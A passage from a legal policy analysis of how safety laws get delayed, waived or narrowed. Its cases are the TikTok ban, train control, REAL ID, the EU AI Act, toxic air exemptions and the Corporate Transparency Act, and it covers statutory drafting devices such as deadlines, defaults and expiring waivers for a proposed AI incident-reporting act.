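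The petitioners' January date makes more sense for a challenge to the sale. Trump's September determination depended on agreements that the parties had not yet signed, and under the government's count, the right to sue would have expired four weeks before the sale closed. But the government can reply that Trump made only one formal determination, and that a social media post is not another. The January date also may not make the challenge to the pauses timely, since Trump ordered the last of them in September. The petition calls the failure to investigate a continuing violation, and the statute does not say when the 90 days begin for something that officials never did.

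#### Progress of the case

On April 29, the D.C. Circuit accepted the amended petition in *Tan v. Trump* (2026) and let Doe remain anonymous, but declined for the time being to speed up the case. On May 21, the government asked the court to dismiss the case. On July 20, Judges Karen Henderson and Robert Wilkins referred that request to the panel that will hear the merits, without accepting or rejecting the government's arguments. The challengers still have to win on standing and timing, but they may be able to argue the whole case at once.

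In August, the court gave the government until October 20 to file an index of the official record behind its decisions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on November 16, 2026, ends with a clerk's order of November 6 and shows no ruling on the request to dismiss. Almost ten months after the sale closed, the court had not decided whether anyone in the case could challenge it.

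### Wording that a court can enforce

The nuclear waste law required a yes-or-no decision by a certain date, while the TikTok law required investigations but set no deadline. Small changes to the Incident Act's wording would greatly affect what a judge could do.

| Wording in the Incident Act | What a federal court could probably order |
|---|---|
| A developer that reports late "shall pay" a penalty. | Nothing, if the attorney general does not sue. |
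| Commerce "shall promote" prompt reporting. | Nothing specific, because Commerce chooses how to do it. |
| The attorney general "shall investigate" potential violations. | Perhaps an investigation, but not a particular finding. |
| Commerce "shall define" a serious incident within one year. | A definition, but not necessarily a broad one. |
| Commerce "shall grant or deny" a petition to widen the definition within 180 days, for reasons of public safety. | An answer, and a new one if Commerce relies on other reasons. |
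| Commerce "shall publish" each incident report within 30 days of receiving it. | Publication of the report. |

The publication duty is probably the easiest to enforce. It leaves Commerce little to decide, and the act could give anyone who requests a report the right to sue if Commerce withholds it. That person would have a concrete injury of the kind the Court recognized in *Akins*. But a court could not order Commerce to publish reports it had never received, so the right to sue would not help much if developers stopped reporting.

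To deal with developers that do not report, Congress could require the attorney general to investigate each credible complaint and publish a finding, with reasons, within 90 days. It could let people injured by an incident sue if the finding is late or irrational. The time limit for suing should start when the finding is published or, if there is none, only when the attorney general acts. Each of these provisions would give a judge something definite to order.

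Congress could also try to let those people get a court order requiring the attorney general to sue the developer. *Texas* left open whether that would be constitutional, so a careful drafter would put that right in a separate provision that a court could strike down without affecting the duty to investigate.

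## Safety and disclosure laws that were delayed, waived or narrowed

Trump paused the TikTok ban without using the extension that Congress had written into the law. Governments can also delay or weaken a law less conspicuously, when a legislature moves the start date or officials use an exception in the statute to excuse most of the people it covers. This happened to American laws on train safety, identity cards, toxic air pollution and company ownership, and to the European Union's AI Act.

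### Automatic train brakes

In September 2008, a commuter train near Los Angeles ran past a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been sending text messages. Within weeks, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required railroads to install positive train control, a system that automatically stops a train before certain accidents, such as a collision or a derailment caused by speeding. The requirement covered lines used by intercity or commuter trains and lines used to carry chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. Railroads had until December 31, 2015, to install the system (Sumwalt, 2018).

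Congress left the design of positive train control to the railroads. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* notes that the law defined the system by what it had to prevent rather than in technical terms. Trains often run on several companies' tracks, so each railroad's equipment also had to work with the other railroads' equipment. A railroad analyst quoted by Courthouse News called the project "expensive, complicated and time consuming".

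By 2015 most railroads were far from finished installing the system. They warned that they would stop carrying passengers and the most dangerous chemicals on January 1, 2016, because continuing would break the law. In October 2015, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. It also let railroads request up to two more years if they met certain criteria, including having installed all their equipment and acquired the radio frequencies they needed. Sumwalt (2018) told Congress in February that most railroads would miss the new deadline as well. More than 40 railroads met the final deadline of December 31, 2020, according to Progressive Railroading (2021), so the system came into full use five years late.

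The NTSB had wanted automatic braking for half a century. It investigated 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that it believes positive train control would have prevented, and it estimated that the system could have saved 303 lives (CNN, 2019). Most of those deaths happened before Congress required the system in 2008, so the total overstates the harm from the delay. In his February testimony, Sumwalt gave a narrower count of 22 accidents investigated since the 2008 law, with 23 deaths, more than 314 injuries and over $126 million in property damage. Even this count includes accidents before the original deadline, such as one in Minnesota in 2010.

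In December 2017, during the five-year extension, an Amtrak train derailed in Washington state, killing three passengers and injuring 57 people. The safety board said the system could have prevented the derailment. The effect of refusing the extension is less certain, because the railroads could not have finished in two months, and a shutdown would have sent commuters onto the roads, where travel is more dangerous. Congress might have done more good by demanding proof of progress in 2011 or 2012 than by holding to the deadline in 2015.

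### REAL ID

The REAL ID Act of 2005 set minimum standards for state driver's licenses, as the commission on the September 11 attacks had recommended. Starting three years after enactment, the act barred federal agencies from accepting a license "for any official purpose" from a state that did not meet the standards. Boarding a commercial flight was an official purpose, so the rule should have applied at airports from May 11, 2008. It began to apply there on May 7, 2025, almost 17 years later.

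Congress depended on the states to issue the new licenses, but the penalty for a state's refusal fell on its residents, who would be unable to fly. More than a dozen states passed laws refusing to take part, mostly because of the cost and the threat to privacy. The Department of Homeland Security was also late, publishing its final standards only in January 2008, four months before the deadline.

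The act let the department give more time to a state with an "adequate justification". The department gave extensions to every state, including Montana, whose attorney general had written to say that the state would not comply. To enforce the act, the government would have had to turn away travelers for their states' failure to comply. The same problem arose at each new deadline, and the department kept postponing enforcement.

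Then the pandemic closed licensing offices. In March 2020, Congress ordered the department to extend the latest deadline, October 1, 2020, by about a year. The department later extended it twice more on its own, to May 2023 and then to May 2025. Even after enforcement began, airport officers let people without a compliant license fly if they passed extra checks.

The department had a good reason to give states more time in 2008, when they had barely seen the standards, and another in 2020. Between those dates, much of the unreadiness came from states that opposed the law and chose not to comply. Refusal to comply is an odd "justification" for more time, but nobody forced the department to defend reading the word that way. The harm from the delays is hard to estimate because no agency can count the frauds or attacks that better licenses would have stopped.

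### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats some AI systems as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or judge whether someone should get a loan. Their developers must assess and reduce risks, test for accuracy, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These requirements were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

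On November 19, 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a delay as part of a larger package on digital rules, saying that the technical standards were not ready. Many of the act's duties are general, such as the requirement that a system have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these terms into detailed specifications, and a company that followed them could presume that it complied with the law. The bodies had missed their 2025 deadline. Without standards, a company would have to decide for itself what "appropriate" meant and risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue if a regulator disagreed.

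The Commission wanted the duties to begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or by a final date at the latest. The European Parliament and the member governments replaced this with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, told its members that the duties now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun.

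The disadvantage of fixed dates is that the standards could be late again. But fixed dates prevent the Commission from deciding when the law begins, and they help companies plan.

The EU did not suspend the rest of the act, including its bans on practices such as social scoring and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. Legislators also added two bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026. One covers AI that generates sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that they eased requirements for certain categories of business.

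More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the Commission's package in 2025 as a retreat on digital rights. Critics have a good argument that the delay leaves people unprotected. A job applicant whom a biased system rejects in early 2027, for example, will lack protections the original act promised, even though a developer can test for bias without an official standard. The act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a 16-month delay may exempt some systems for much longer.

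The missing standards were a problem, especially for small companies that cannot risk guessing wrong about what a regulator will accept. They also gave companies that disliked the duties a convenient reason to ask for a delay. In July 2025, the heads of dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, partly because they thought the rules would make Europe less competitive. If the standards are ready in 2027 and companies still ask for another delay, it will be easier to tell whether the missing standards or dislike of the duties mattered more.

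### Toxic air pollution

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit hazardous pollutants such as mercury and ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Section 112(i)(4) lets the president exempt a facility from a limit for up to two years after determining that the technology to meet the limit is "not available" and that an exemption is in the country's national security interests. The president can renew the exemption for up to two years at a time and must report each exemption and renewal to Congress.

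No president used this power until 2025. In March of that year, the EPA invited companies to request exemptions by email. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026), a ProPublica investigation based on 3,000 pages of those emails, counted more than 180 exempted facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico. About 250,000 people live within a mile of one. NRDC, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions, reports in *A Free Pass to Polluters* that they cover a third of coal-fired power plants, a quarter of chemical manufacturers and nearly half of commercial sterilization plants. They also cover one of the two main copper smelters and every plant that makes coke, a fuel for steelmaking, or processes taconite, a type of iron ore.

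#### Whether the conditions were met

Trump made both determinations. His proclamation on coke plants, quoted in a court filing by Earthjustice (2025), states that the technology the plants need to comply on time "does not exist in a commercially viable form". But six weeks earlier, the EPA had concluded that the plants would not "face significant immediate compliance challenges". Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), an essay by an NRDC lawyer in the litigation, points out this contradiction and two others. Some coal plants and sterilizers got exemptions although their own emissions data showed they could already meet the limits. Chemical plants were excused from some duties that need little new technology, such as checking more often for leaks.

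The lawyer represents one side, but the objection about plants that could already comply is hard to answer, because technology that a plant is already using is available to it. Other plants may have had a better case, for instance if they needed equipment that takes years to order and install. The proclamations are little more than a page each and contain no analysis of individual plants, so a reader cannot tell which plants had that better case.

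The government's best reply is that Congress made the decision depend only on what the president "determines". It did not require hearings, published evidence or the EPA's agreement. Congress also let the president determine whether the TikTok sale met that law's two tests.

#### The lawsuits

Environmental groups have filed five lawsuits in the federal trial court in Washington. In the chemical plant case, the government first argued that the groups lacked standing because they had not shown an injury from every exempted facility, according to Law360's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services et al v. Donald Trump et al*. The U.S. government's *Government Response Plaintiff Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the Clean Air Act's own judicial review process rules out the lawsuit, that the court may not order relief against the president, and that the EPA is the wrong defendant.

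The groups claim that Trump exceeded his powers under the statute, as the challengers in *Tan v. Trump* do over TikTok. The government wants the court to apply a strict test from *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), in which the Supreme Court largely limited such claims to cases where an official violates a specific prohibition in a statute. If that test applies, the groups will have to argue that the two conditions amount to a prohibition. They respond that otherwise a president could exempt any plant by writing "I determine". The Just Security essay cites a recent Supreme Court opinion in *Trump v. Cook* for the principle that a decision reserved for the president still needs a lawful reason.

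Delay has helped the government in the coal plant case. Twelve groups sued in June 2025, and in September the judge paused the lawsuit because the EPA was reconsidering the pollution rule itself. The groups warned that this would let the agency "perpetually dodge review", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. The judge declined to restart the case. In February 2026, the EPA told the court that it had taken final action on its proposal to repeal the rule, and in March the court put the case on hold again. As of late July, the docket showed no decision on the exemptions.

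That month, Trump exempted about 20 more chemical plants from an air pollution rule. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026) says the rule was meant to reduce emissions at more than 200 plants.

#### The cost

NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump* reports that the EPA had estimated its chemical plant rule would prevent more than 6,200 tons of toxic pollution and reduce cancer risks in nearby communities by 96%. These forecasts are for the whole rule, but the original exemptions covered about a quarter of the plants for two years. Nobody has measured how much extra illness the exemptions will cause. NRDC also blames the exemptions for a surge in pollution from coal plants. But the new coal limits were not due to apply until July 2027, so the exemptions cannot have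 directly permitted that pollution. They may have discouraged owners from investing in cleaner equipment, as the lawsuit claims.

### Who owns American companies

Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on January 1, 2021, when it overrode President Trump's veto of the defense bill that contained it. Trump had objected to other parts of the bill. Criminals often hide money in shell companies whose records do not name the real owners. The act required most small companies to report the people who own or control them to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN would keep the names in a database for law enforcement.

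The act exempted many kinds of business and let the treasury secretary exempt "any entity or class of entities" by regulation. The secretary first had to determine that reports from those companies "would not serve the public interest" and "would not be highly useful" in fighting money laundering and other crimes. The attorney general and the homeland security secretary also had to agree in writing.

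#### From a promise not to enforce to a final rule

Companies formed before 2024 were supposed to report by January 1, 2025. Two federal judges in Texas blocked the requirement nationwide, one shortly before that date and one shortly after. When the last of those orders was lifted on February 18, FinCEN gave most companies until March 21.

On March 2, the Treasury announced that it would not penalize American companies or their owners, either for missing the existing deadlines or after it changed the rule, according to the press release reproduced in Foley & Lardner's *Treasury Department Announces Suspension of Enforcement of Corporate Transparency Act* (2025). The Treasury made this decision before it started making the new rule.

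FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule published on March 26, exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report their owners, but not American ones. FinCEN said it did not take comments beforehand because companies would otherwise have had to comply by March 21 with a requirement that might soon be removed. But FinCEN had set that deadline itself a month earlier and could have moved it again. It acknowledged in the rule that the act allowed it to give most companies until January 2026.

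FinCEN promised a final rule in 2025 but issued it in August 2026. The rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), took effect on August 14 and kept the exemptions with limited changes. In the U.S. Treasury Department's press release, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the result "a victory for common sense and American small businesses". The department also said it would delete the information Americans had already reported.

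#### The stated reason and the missing estimate

The Treasury's main reason was the burden on small businesses, most of which have nothing to hide. FinCEN expected the exemption to save about $9 billion a year. It had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion on their first reports, and it believed they had already incurred about 40% of the first-year costs.

FinCEN did not estimate the lost benefits in dollars, and it described its earlier estimates of the information's value as "partially speculative". That is fair, since the database was new, but the public has a precise figure for the savings and no estimate of the crimes that police might fail to solve. In 2022, the Treasury had called the lack of timely ownership information a key weakness in the country's defenses against money laundering. FinCEN answered in the interim rule that banks still have to identify a company's owners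 when the company opens an account.

The burden on business is relevant to the first condition, the public interest, but has little bearing on the second, whether the reports would be "highly useful" to investigators. On the second condition, FinCEN gave few details beyond stating that the two other departments agreed with its conclusion. The government can point out that Congress did not limit the size of an exempt "class", but an exception that covers nearly every company leaves very little of the law in effect.

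#### The challenge by the states

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026, to restore the reporting duty. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says the exemptions cover 99.9% of businesses. The states argue that FinCEN rewrote the act, gave no reasonable explanation, did not properly consult the two departments, and violated the Take Care Clause. The states are more likely to get a ruling on the merits than someone demanding a prosecution, because they are challenging a published rule.

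Other states oppose the act itself. More than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court in June to hear a case against it, arguing that states should regulate corporations, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). The exemption has drawn a bipartisan outcry from lawmakers, according to *Senators, Law Enforcement Groups, and Transparency Advocates Condemn Final Rule* (2026), a newsletter from the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency.

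For now, American companies do not have to report their beneficial owners. FinCEN plans to finish deleting the data they already filed by February 2027, and the states suing over the rule have asked the court to stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. A later administration could reverse the rule fairly easily, but it could not recover deleted records. It would have to ask millions of companies to file again, and some would no longer exist.

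### Unreadiness and opposition

| Law | Original start | Position in December 2026 | Who changed it | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train brakes | End of 2015 | In use since the end of 2020 | Congress | Cost and technical difficulty |
| REAL ID | May 2008 | Enforced at airports since May 2025 | Mostly the Department of Homeland Security | States not ready, then the pandemic |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | August 2026 and August 2027 | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 | European Parliament and member governments | Missing technical standards |
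| Toxic air limits | Different for each industry | Two-year exemptions for about 200 facilities | The president | No available technology, national security |
| Corporate Transparency Act | January 2025 for most companies | American companies exempt | The Treasury | Burden on small businesses |

The train delay is the clearest case of companies not being ready to comply. Railroads could not buy a finished system and switch it on. They kept building it during the delay, and Congress reserved the last two years for companies that had made progress. The same signs can help test other claims that companies are not ready.

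In the two cases where the Trump administration used an exemption clause, it did so mainly because it opposed the requirements. The Treasury permanently ended a reporting duty even though it had a working reporting system that companies were already using. Trump exempted plants that could already meet the pollution limits, while the EPA worked to repeal at least one of the rules.

REAL ID and the AI Act fall between these. Unreadiness is also partly a choice, because people who expect a delay have less reason to prepare. An agency that dislikes a law can cause the delay itself by writing its rules slowly and then asking for more time because the rules are missing. If Commerce had not defined "serious incident" by the Incident Act's start date, developers could fairly ask for a postponement, whatever the reason for Commerce's failure.

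These five laws were chosen because they were delayed, waived or narrowed, so they cannot show how often that happens to safety laws. Many others took effect on time and attracted no attention. The five also cannot show which kind of delay does the most harm. The harm from the train delay is the best measured, because the safety board investigates crashes and counts the deaths, but it may not be the greatest, since no one keeps a similar list of frauds that an ownership database would have exposed.

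### When the legislature makes the change

Congress and the EU's legislators were changing their own laws, so the main objection to the TikTok pauses does not apply to those changes. Legislators have to agree on the new text, and opponents can vote against it or ask for something in return. EU legislators agreed to a delay in return for fixed dates and new bans. Colorado's legislature also postponed the state's AI law before it took effect.

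Even a lawful delay can be a bad decision. Congress delayed its train-brake requirement two months before a threatened shutdown, and the EU finished approving its own delay with less than a week to spare. By then, refusing would have caused serious disruption, so the companies that were furthest behind had the most bargaining power. Legislators could have kept more options open by checking progress earlier.

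Some of the executive's delays may be legitimate. Congress gave Homeland Security, the Treasury and the president the powers they relied on, and a court could find that they used those powers properly. The dispute is about whether the facts met the conditions for using them, and so far the executive has mostly decided that itself. The Incident Act's waiver would be even easier to use than the Clean Air Act's exemption, because the president would have to certify only that a delay served the national interest.

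## Writing a law so that it takes effect when officials do nothing

The Treasury could exempt nearly every American company from ownership reporting because Congress had let it decide which companies to exempt. Congress can leave officials less to decide by putting companies' duties in the statute itself, choosing in advance what happens if an agency misses a deadline, and limiting how long anyone may postpone the law. The argument for this is that large companies usually follow a clear legal duty even if nobody seems likely to enforce it, as Apple and Google did when the TikTok ban began.

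### Duties that start on a fixed date

The simplest method is to write a duty that applies without an agency rule. In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, Congress banned companies from putting bulk liquid hazardous waste in landfills. The ban took effect six months after enactment, whether or not the EPA acted.

A duty like this has to be clear enough for companies to follow without further guidance, so Congress sometimes wrote a temporary technical standard into the statute. New landfills, for example, needed two liners to stop leaks, and the EPA had two years to publish the details. Until it did, a company could use as the lower liner at least three feet of compacted clay that let water through no faster than a stated rate. Companies therefore knew what to build even if the EPA published nothing. A similar fallback in the EU AI Act might have weakened the case for postponing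 the Act when its technical standards were late, though an "appropriate" level of accuracy for every kind of AI system is much harder to define than a clay liner.

The main objection to detailed statutes is that they go out of date. A definition of a serious AI incident written in 2026 could miss the most dangerous incidents of 2029, and Congress might take years to amend it. The 1984 law partly solves this problem. Congress listed concentrations above which it would restrict liquid wastes, such as 500 milligrams of lead per liter, and told the EPA to substitute stricter limits when necessary to protect health. It gave the agency no power to loosen them. Giving an agency power only to tighten limits lets it update the law when it is willing to, without letting a hostile agency weaken the law. However, only Congress can then correct a limit that turns out to be too strict.

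### Deadlines for agencies

Congress often can't write the details of a law itself, so it orders an agency to write them by a certain date. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008), the main study of these deadlines, compared federal rulemakings with and without them. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) reports many of the study's figures. About 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. The average rulemaking took 511 days, and a deadline shortened the process by about 100 days. But agencies met the deadline in only 27% of cases. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) reports that they finished 386 days late on average, or 508 days late for significant rules.

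The 100-day figure is only a rough estimate of how much time deadlines save. Gersen and O'Connell found that Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules. These rules may take longer to write, which would make the estimate too low, or they may have more political support, which would make it too high. Agencies with deadlines were also more likely to issue interim final rules, which generally take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Agencies may therefore have saved some of the time by consulting the public less.

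Other counts show that agencies often miss deadlines, although the rates vary. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester 2024) reports that federal agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total. Yeatman (2014), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group critical of federal regulation, found that the EPA was late on 196 of 200 duties it carried out under three clean air programs, by an average of more than five and a half years. Yeatman blames Congress for assigning the work without providing enough money.

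Many deadlines are also unrealistic. A Public Citizen study described in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) found that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years from its first appearance on an agency's agenda, and almost four years at the EPA. The Incident Act gives the Commerce Department one year to define a serious incident, a deadline the department could miss even if it supported the act.

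Deadlines probably help least when the president opposes the law. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws passed between 1995 and 2014, argues that deadlines spur agencies more when one party controls both Congress and the presidency than when the branches disagree about policy. Under one-party control, officials want to finish before their party loses power. An administration that opposes the law has a reason to delay. A court could still order it to write the overdue rule, but could not require the rule to be strong.

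Wu proposes that courts review an agency's rules less strictly when the agency issues them on time. This could help a short-staffed agency that wants to carry out the law, since preparing for lawsuits takes time. Wu accepts that this approach may never be suitable when an agency and Congress strongly disagree. A Commerce Department that opposed the law, for example, could publish a very narrow definition on time and use the relaxed review to protect it from challenge.

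### The hazardous-waste default

Congress can write a default that takes effect automatically if officials miss a deadline. American lawyers call this a hammer. The 1984 amendments included a mild hammer and a severe one, which makes them unusually useful for comparing the two.

Congress ordered the EPA to divide most of the existing hazardous wastes into three groups. For each group, the agency had to restrict disposal on land and set standards for treating the waste to make it less dangerous. The deadlines were August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990, starting with the wastes that were most hazardous and produced in the largest volumes.

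If the EPA missed either of the first two dates for a waste, a company could still put that waste in a landfill or storage pond, but only if the site met the new requirements for liners and groundwater monitoring and the company certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. If the EPA had still not acted on a waste by May 8, 1990, all disposal of it on land became illegal.

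The EPA's rules for the first two groups took effect on the dates of the deadlines, according to a table reproduced by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides. But the agency left some wastes in each group without treatment standards, so the mild default, which it called the "soft hammer", applied to them. The second rule set standards for some of the wastes left over from the first (EPA 1989). The agency announced the last rule on May 8, 1990, the day the complete ban would have begun. That rule covered 349 listed wastes, and the agency expected it to cost companies $350 million to $440 million a year (EPA 1990). The rule also set standards for wastes still under the soft hammer.

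Congress set another deadline without a default. For each waste the EPA listed as hazardous after 1984, the agency had six months to decide whether to restrict its disposal. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* acknowledges that the agency missed these deadlines. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and the EPA agreed to a schedule in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. A 1992 rule dealt with some of the overdue wastes, and the agency issued further rules until 1998.

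| Consequence of missing the deadline | What the EPA did |
|---|---|
| Complete ban on land disposal | Issued its last rule on the day of the deadline |
| Landfill allowed under stricter conditions | Issued rules on time but left some wastes for later |
| None written into the law | Missed the deadlines and acted under a court settlement |

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the defaults. The agency had 66 months for the last group of older wastes but only six months for each new one. It could also leave some wastes under the mild default because it had until 1990 to finish. Still, the same agency, working under the same statute, finished the work when failure would have led to a complete ban.

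The complete ban worked partly because it threatened the companies. Chemical manufacturers and oil refiners needed somewhere to put their waste, so they had a strong reason to want the EPA to finish its rules, even rules they disliked. Officials sympathetic to industry had the same reason. When companies prefer the default to the likely rule, they have a reason to want the agency to do nothing.

A severe default can also fail if companies can't comply and persuade Congress to remove it. Railroads obtained five more years to install automatic brakes by warning that they would otherwise stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals. The hazardous-waste law reduced this risk by allowing limited extensions while companies built treatment plants. But a court later held that some of the 1990 treatment standards did not deal with all the hazardous substances that might be in the waste. Haste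 may have contributed to these gaps, although courts also overturn rules that agencies took years to write.

### The food-label default

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required most packaged food to carry standard information about calories, fat and other nutrients. The health department, acting through the FDA, had 12 months to propose detailed rules and 24 months to issue final ones. If it missed the second deadline, the proposed rules would become final automatically.

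The FDA published its main proposals on November 27, 1991, 19 days late, and received more than 40,000 comments. It had not issued final rules by November 8, 1992, so the proposals became final that day. The FDA announced different final rules on December 2 and published them on January 6, 1993. On the same day, it revoked the rules that had become final automatically 59 days earlier, before any company had to print a label that followed them.

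FDA's *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993) explains that the agency didn't keep the automatic rules because those rules did not reflect the public comments and companies might have had to redesign their labels twice. FDA gave food companies until May 1994 to comply with most of the new requirements, using an extension that Congress had allowed for economic hardship. The agency considered the default a success because it had pushed everyone to settle their disagreements.

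Independent research partly supports the FDA's view. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that the default helped the agency reach decisions and strengthened its position against food companies and other parts of the executive. Anyone who delayed the final rules risked getting the proposed ones. But according to the Congressional Research Service, Magill also found that the FDA neglected other work, left some decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to resolve certain scientific questions.

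This is weak evidence that a default can overcome a hostile agency, because the FDA wanted new labels and had begun its own reform in 1989. The law turned proposed rules into final ones, so a hostile FDA could have defeated it by proposing nothing, or by proposing weak rules and letting them take effect. Congress used the same device for dietary supplements in 1992, according to the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet, and that version also depended on the FDA's proposal.

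The FDA quickly revoked the automatic rules without taking comments on the revocation, arguing that it had already consulted the public on their replacements. Its reasons were fairly good, but a later agency might use similar reasoning to replace a strong default with a weak rule. Congress can prevent this by writing the default into the statute as a minimum, which an agency could add to but could not go below without a new law.

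Congress has also tried penalizing the agency instead of changing what companies must do. In an appropriations law for 1988, it withheld part of the budget of certain transportation offices until the government issued a rule. Such a penalty could motivate officials who want to keep their programs, but a president who wants to close the office might welcome it.

### Approval schemes in which silence means no

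Under an approval scheme, a company may not act until officials give permission. The 1984 law, for example, banned companies from putting bulk liquid hazardous waste in salt domes, mines or caves until the EPA had found the practice safe after public hearings, set standards for the sites and issued a permit for the particular site. If the EPA did nothing, the ban continued.

A company that needs permission before it can act has a strong reason to lobby or sue an agency that delays, whereas a company that benefits when nobody investigates it has no reason to complain. The company seeking permission may still have to wait. In *In re Barr Laboratories*, a generic drug company lost its lawsuit even though the FDA had missed the statutory deadline for reviewing applications.

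Requiring approval works less well when the executive opposes the law, because officials can approve everything without examining each application. Similarly, Trump exempted plants from air pollution limits in proclamations that did not analyze them individually. Congress can make blanket approvals harder by requiring a separate decision for each applicant, with published evidence and reasons that a court can review. That also creates more work for an honest agency and could delay useful products.

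The other weakness is that a company can act without approval, and the attorney general may refuse to penalize it. An approval scheme works best when other companies check for approval. For example, Congress could forbid cloud providers to host unapproved AI models. Even then, a provider that expected no penalty might host the model, as Oracle and Akamai did with TikTok.

### Waivers that expire

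Almost any law needs a way to handle emergencies and honest mistakes, and the 1984 law shows how Congress can allow delays without letting them continue indefinitely. The EPA could postpone a ban on a particular waste if there were too few safe treatment plants, but only until the earliest date that enough would be available, and for no more than two years. It could give an individual company another year if the company had a binding contract to build or obtain treatment capacity and circumstances beyond its control had delayed the work. The agency had to take public comments and consult the affected states first, and it could renew the extension only once. During any delay, a company that used a landfill had to use one that met the new safety requirements.

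These conditions depend on facts that outsiders can check, such as a contract or the number of treatment plants. The Incident Act's waiver clause depends on "national interest", which is mostly a matter of the president's judgment. The Clean Air Act's exemption falls in between, because it depends partly on a factual question that Congress left the president to answer.

A stronger waiver for the Incident Act might let Commerce postpone publication of a single incident report for up to 60 days if the developer showed that publication would expose a flaw it was still fixing. The developer would still have to send Commerce the full report on time, and Commerce would have to publish its decision and reasons without revealing the flaw. The postponement would end automatically, and any longer delay would require a new law. Congress could let people affected by the incident ask a court to review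 whether the evidence supported the decision, though they would still need standing.

Narrow conditions reduce abuse of the waiver, but a president can still ignore the waiver clause, as Trump ignored the extension clause in the TikTok law. Congress could state that no executive order or letter may postpone the duty except through the waiver clause. This would mainly help in a later lawsuit, by making it harder for a company to argue that it reasonably relied on a promise made outside that clause.

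### Time limits longer than a presidency

The government usually has five years to sue for civil penalties, so a president who serves two full terms could ignore a violation from the first year in office until it is too late to sue.

In April 2024, Congress doubled the statute of limitations for violations of the main economic sanctions laws from five years to ten. It passed the TikTok law in the same package but left that law's limit at five years. A ten-year limit would have allowed lawsuits over the earliest TikTok violations until January 2035 and over the latest until January 2036, instead of 2030 and 2031. That would cover all of the next presidential term and at least two years of the one after it.

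A longer time limit for bringing cases makes a president's promise not to enforce the law less valuable to companies, without requiring anyone to act immediately. But witnesses forget things, and companies that acted in good faith remain at risk for longer. Congress would have to require companies to keep their records for the same ten years, or the extra time might be of little use. A company could still argue that it relied on an official statement that its conduct was legal.

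For hidden violations, Congress could start the limitations period when the government learns of the incident, with an outer limit so that liability does not last forever. This would matter more for AI incidents than for TikTok, because everyone could see that TikTok was operating.

### What the TikTok law shows about automatic duties

The TikTok law already used several of these devices, but the hosts obeyed it for only about 12 hours. It applied directly from a fixed date, without needing an agency rule, and allowed only one limited extension.

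Automatic duties can still be useful. Without the fixed date, Trump could have left the ban inactive by never issuing a rule. Because the ban was already in force, he had to sign public orders, and the companies could still be penalized later.

Duties that take effect automatically are likely to help more when officials neglect to enforce a law than when they publicly promise not to sue, because such a promise removes much of the uncertainty that makes companies comply.

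### One reporting clause in four versions

The Incident Act's reporting duty could use any of these wordings:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Deadline | Developers shall report each serious incident to Commerce within 15 days. Commerce shall define "serious incident" within one year of enactment. |
| Default | The same, but if Commerce misses its deadline, "serious incident" means any event in which a model causes a death or a major breach of computer security, until Commerce issues a final rule. |
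| Fixed definition | Starting one year after enactment, developers shall publish a report on each such event within 15 days. Commerce may add other kinds of incident but may not remove any. |
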